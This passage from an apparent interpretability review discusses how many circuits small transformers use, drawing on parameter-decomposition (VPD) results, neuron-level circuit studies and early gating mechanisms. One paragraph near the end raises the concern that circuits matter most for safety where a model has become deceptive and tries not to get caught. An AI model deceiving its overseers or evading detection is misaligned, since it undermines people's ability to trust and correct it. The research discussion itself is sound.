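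Another network had 30 inputs in six groups of five that were always on or off together. The method could use up to eight parts and used six, one for each group. In a network with four hidden layers that squares five inputs, it again found one part per input, but the error was 32 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to a setting that allowed less than one part per input on average.

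In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. They tested it on a two-layer network that must find an earlier occurrence of a marker in a sequence and repeat the token that followed it. The first layer must add information about the preceding token at each position, and the second must use this to find the token that followed the marker. The decomposition recovered both steps. It used one part in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one token out of 128.

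These results are encouraging, but the circuits are few and simple. The rotation network would be a harder test and closer to the packing picture, because it has hundreds of known circuits that run through several layers in the presence of noise.

### Counts in language models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed the 28 million weights that do not convert tokens to or from vectors. The layers are as wide as those of GPT-2 Small, and each has two MLP matrices and four attention matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens supply information to the current one, and the value and output matrices determine what information those tokens supply.

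In each layer, the decomposition could use up to 3,072 parts for the first MLP matrix and 3,584 for the second, 512 each for the query and key matrices, and 1,024 each for the value and output matrices. Most of these parts were unused.

| Layer | Parts available | Parts in use | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
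| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

On average, a matrix has 416 parts in use, of which 8.5 are active on a given token. The numbers vary widely between matrices. In the second layer's attention, the query matrix has 15 parts in use, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226 and the output matrix 97.

The model uses too few parts to require superposition. Without it, each of the 24 matrices could have 768 parts, or 18,432 in total, and the model uses little more than half that many. Some matrices in the first and fourth layers may have more than 768, but the average is well below that. The number of circuits is probably lower than the number of parts, because one circuit can have parts in several matrices. However, the results agree well with the prediction that few circuits are active at once, since only 2 per cent of the parts in use are active on a typical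 token.

The number of active parts does not seem to depend on how many the researchers make available. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available parts, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. When they ran the same check on transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a large set of sparse features, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion to the number available.

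The active parts don't account for everything the model does. The original model has a cross-entropy loss of 2.71 on new text. With only the active parts switched on, the loss is 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Removing idle parts can also change the output. When the optimiser searched for harmful combinations to remove for 20 steps, the output changed moderately, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83 from the original. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.

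Even so, individual parts can be quite specific. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in one MLP matrix that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. They rewrote the output direction of one of these parts, which made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. They had picked an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes a similar experiment with a part related to German. Changing the strength of this part removed the model's ability to predict German, and damaged its English less than conventional fine-tuning on the same small amount of German text. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that ranks such interventions above descriptions of when a part is active.

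Decompositions of larger models have not yet produced comparable counts. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They used 24,576 parts for the first and 36,864 for each of the others, with an average of 32 active per token. They chose these numbers in advance, so the numbers are not evidence of massive superposition. They also dropped VPD's requirement that idle parts be removable in any combination. That requirement stops VPD from dividing one mechanism into many.

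Their comparison also casts doubt on whether VPD works on larger models. A language model was given four texts on which one part was active and one text on which a different part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. For the Gemma matrix, it picked correctly 62 per cent of the time with the parts found by Cao and colleagues, but 20 per cent of the time with VPD's parts, no better than guessing.

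Bushnaq remarked in December 2025, when he and Linsefors published the rotation test, that in his first decompositions of GPT-2 Small, the model rarely had even as many rank-one parts as there are neurons in a layer. He doubted that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight, and pointed out that if he was right, researchers would have far fewer circuits to interpret.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at neurons instead of weights in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model has to continue with "has" or "have". They scored each MLP neuron by its effect on this choice, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average values. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough to preserve the choice almost completely. Setting only those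 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

Earlier researchers had concluded that neurons were a poor unit for finding circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this conclusion to those researchers measuring the MLP layer's output, after its second matrix had mixed the neurons together. Circuits measured there are about 100 times as large as circuits measured before the mixing.

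This result fits the prediction that a circuit uses a small share of the neurons. However, a model with neurons dedicated to each circuit would give the same result, and the experiment doesn't show whether other circuits also use the 200 neurons. The experiment also tests only one combination of removals. In the online announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues write that searching for harmful combinations of removals seemed important for identifying the right parts, and that this casts some doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks.

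### Why the count might be low

Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest that models can memorise many facts with few separate circuits because many facts share a lookup. A model that stores the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris is the capital of France does not need two circuits with separate outputs, because the answer in both cases is "Paris". All the prompts that lead to that answer could use the same neurons. In the packing problem, by contrast, every circuit needs its own readout.

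Christensen and Smith's work on GPT-2 Small shows how one might test this. They decomposed the model on two sentences, about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and Tiger Woods playing golf, and found 96 active parts. In the first MLP layer, two parts were active only on Bryant's name and one only on Woods's. Suppressing these parts made the model much less likely to name the right sport. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the parts carry the fact only from athlete to sport. The parts for the names are separate, but they could still lead to a shared "basketball" lookup later in the model. To find out, one would have to decompose the model on sentences about several basketball players at once.

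Linsefors and Bushnaq also suggest that circuits for memorised facts may be much shallower than the ones in their test, so errors would build up over fewer layers. This would help explain how a model can store many facts even though deep circuits are hard to pack. It doesn't explain a low count, because shallow circuits should be easier to pack in large numbers. At most, each would add parts to fewer matrices.

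A third possibility is that training favours general circuits that each serve many purposes, rather than a separate circuit for each purpose. The parts in the second layer's attention fit this description. One is active on the word "it", another on words that often come before "is", such as "there" and "it", and others on punctuation or conjunctions. But attention layers may not be where a model stores individual facts, so they are weak evidence about the model as a whole.

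The width of the model may also matter. Linsefors estimated that the hand-coded construction only breaks even at 250 times the width of a circuit, which for a layer of width 768 means circuits of three neurons. If each rank-one part is treated as a circuit of width 1, the unspecified constants are set to 1, and 8.5 parts are active per matrix, the average, then the worst-case formula for the corrected construction allows about 1,200 parts in a matrix of width 768. In the fourth layer, where about 15 parts are active per matrix, it allows only about 420, fewer than dedicated neurons would. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula was not made for attention layers, but they suggest that a model this narrow has little to gain from packing. Bushnaq also guessed that much wider models have more circuits relative to their number of neurons.

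Finally, the method may miss circuits. VPD penalises every active part, so it tends to drop those that improve the output only slightly, and the gap between a loss of 2.94 and one of 2.71 is large enough that many of them could be missing. It probably also misses rare circuits. The count of 9,972 excludes parts whose average importance is below one in a million, so it would not include a circuit for a fact that comes up once in ten million tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues usually see a sharp gap between used and unused parts, so few circuits probably lie just below the threshold. But training may never have given very rare circuits parts of their own. The second layer's count of 848 is also doubtful, because its MLP parts interact unusually often and Bushnaq and colleagues think its decomposition may be partly faulty.

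The main obstacle to checking these possibilities in larger models is the amount of computation required. The auxiliary network that estimates importance has eight layers with a width of 2,048 and roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation by looking only for parts that matter on chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder. This makes a particular behaviour easier to study but can't give a total count of the model's parts.

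### Related circuits, connected circuits and circuits that are always on

The packing picture assumes that circuits are independent, but real ones are not. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how often two parts of an MLP matrix have large effects on the same neurons at the same token. In the first layer, most pairs scored far lower than a part scores with itself, as one would expect if unrelated circuits rarely affect the same neurons at once. Most of the exceptions were either among groups of related parts that are active together or involved a few parts that interact with almost all the others. The measure is crude and does not show whether the interactions affect the model's output. Groups of related circuits matter for packing because their errors can add up instead of cancelling, as the shared signal did in the rotation test.

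Circuits in a language model also pass their outputs to one another. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how parts in earlier layers influence parts in later ones when the model closes a bracket or chooses between "his" and "her". The capacity estimates assume the set of active circuits is fixed in advance, but when circuits are connected, an error in an early one can switch on the wrong later one. The tracing shows how strongly one part influences another but not what function connects them, so it doesn't yet show how a model avoids such errors.

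Chains also make it harder to say where one circuit ends. VPD splits individual matrices into rank-one parts, and a separate procedure groups these parts by how often they are active on the same token. This grouping cannot identify a circuit whose steps happen at different tokens, such as one that finds a marker and repeats what followed it. The prediction that circuits span several layers therefore remains largely untested.

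Some mechanisms are almost always active. In the second layer's attention, one query part is active on 96.7 per cent of tokens and one key part on 99.8 per cent. Together they direct attention to the most recent tokens across several attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer). Such parts don't fit the picture of many circuits with only a few active at a time. They don't necessarily refute it, since a model could use some of its capacity for a few permanent mechanisms and hold the others in superposition.

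A reader of the announcement raised a more serious doubt, that the circuits that matter most for safety may be useful on many tokens. The reader's examples were a deceptive character's efforts not to get caught and reasoning that steers a story towards a happy ending. Such circuits might be active on one token in 10,000 in ordinary text, but much more often in a model that later training had made deceptive. The reader also thought transformers don't seem very sparse in general, but allowed that the world they model may have a sparse description. The two attention parts show that VPD can find mechanisms that are nearly always active. It is less clear whether VPD can separate several complicated mechanisms that are active at the same time.

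### Early gates

Gibson pointed out to Linsefors that language models seem to have something like the on-indicators that kept idle circuits silent in the rotation test. Ferrando and colleagues had found features that represent whether a model recognises the person or thing a text is about, and that control whether the model looks up facts about it. According to Gibson, a single neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small does the recognising. The lookup it controls is presumably far more complicated, and researchers at Google DeepMind had tried and failed to work out how such lookups function.

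This supports one element of the packing picture, a simple yes-or-no value that a model computes early and separately from the circuit it controls. The gate is also efficient, since one neuron can keep a large amount of circuitry inactive. But it is much less selective than the on-indicators in the test. It distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and one such gate serves the lookups for many names. Once it is open, some other mechanism has to select the facts about Kobe Bryant and suppress those about Tiger Woods.

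The importance values in VPD cannot fill this gap. They resemble on-indicators because they specify which parts are needed for each token, but the auxiliary network calculates them from activations in all four layers and across the whole text, including later tokens. The model itself has to select circuits using only the information available at the current layer and token. Finding more selective gates would require looking among the model's own activations, then checking that switching one off stops a particular circuit and leaves the others running.
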